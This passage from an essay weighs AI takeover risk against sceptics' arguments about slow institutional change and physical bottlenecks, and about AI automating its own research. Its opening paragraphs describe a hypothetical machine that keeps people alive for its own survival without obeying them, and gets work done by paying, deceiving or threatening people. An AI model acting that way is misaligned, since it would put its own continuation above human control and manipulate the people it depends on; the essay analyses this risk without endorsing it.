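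Persuasion is somewhere in between. Someone who sends a million fraudulent messages can profit if a few hundred people believe them. Winning and keeping a particular official's trust is harder, because a strange remark may make the official suspicious.

Only the last row of the table depends on the abilities that flies have and robots lack. This dependence matters most for outcomes in which people disappear, because a machine that killed everyone before it had robots to run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. A machine that aims to survive therefore has a good reason to keep people alive, but not to obey them. It could get people to do physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them, as human rulers have. A machine could also cause a catastrophe by mistake, without having worked out whether it would survive.

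### The sceptics' case now

The strongest sceptics no longer base their case on what machines cannot do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rearrange its work and decide who is responsible for errors. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On that view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence that a machine could run a company well. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

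Their argument is much better than Dyson's because it does not depend on a comparison with a fruit fly. It is most convincing about beneficial uses, which usually need the cooperation of the people they affect. It is less convincing about harmful ones, because a thief or a hostile government can act without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. Kapoor and his colleagues still call for institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience to AI's risks the most neglected defence.

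Others think that physical competence will remain the bottleneck. This view has roots in Brooks's belief that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence. Suppose it takes ten years to develop a drug, with two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work and trials. If a machine did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take eight years. Speeding up the rest would require better robots, more laboratory workers or simulations good enough to replace some of the experiments. The same limit would slow down anyone who used AI to develop a new weapon or build a factory.

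AI research is the main exception, because its experiments run on computers. Suppose thinking takes half of a project's time and computation takes the other half. An AI that thought instantly would double the project's speed, and one that also got the same information from a tenth of the computation would make it 20 times as fast. The supply of chips and electricity would still limit the number of experiments, but the AI would not need a body to run them. Epoch's test suggests that AI systems were not yet good enough at this research in October 2026, but if they become good enough, their inability to do what a fly does will not hold them back.
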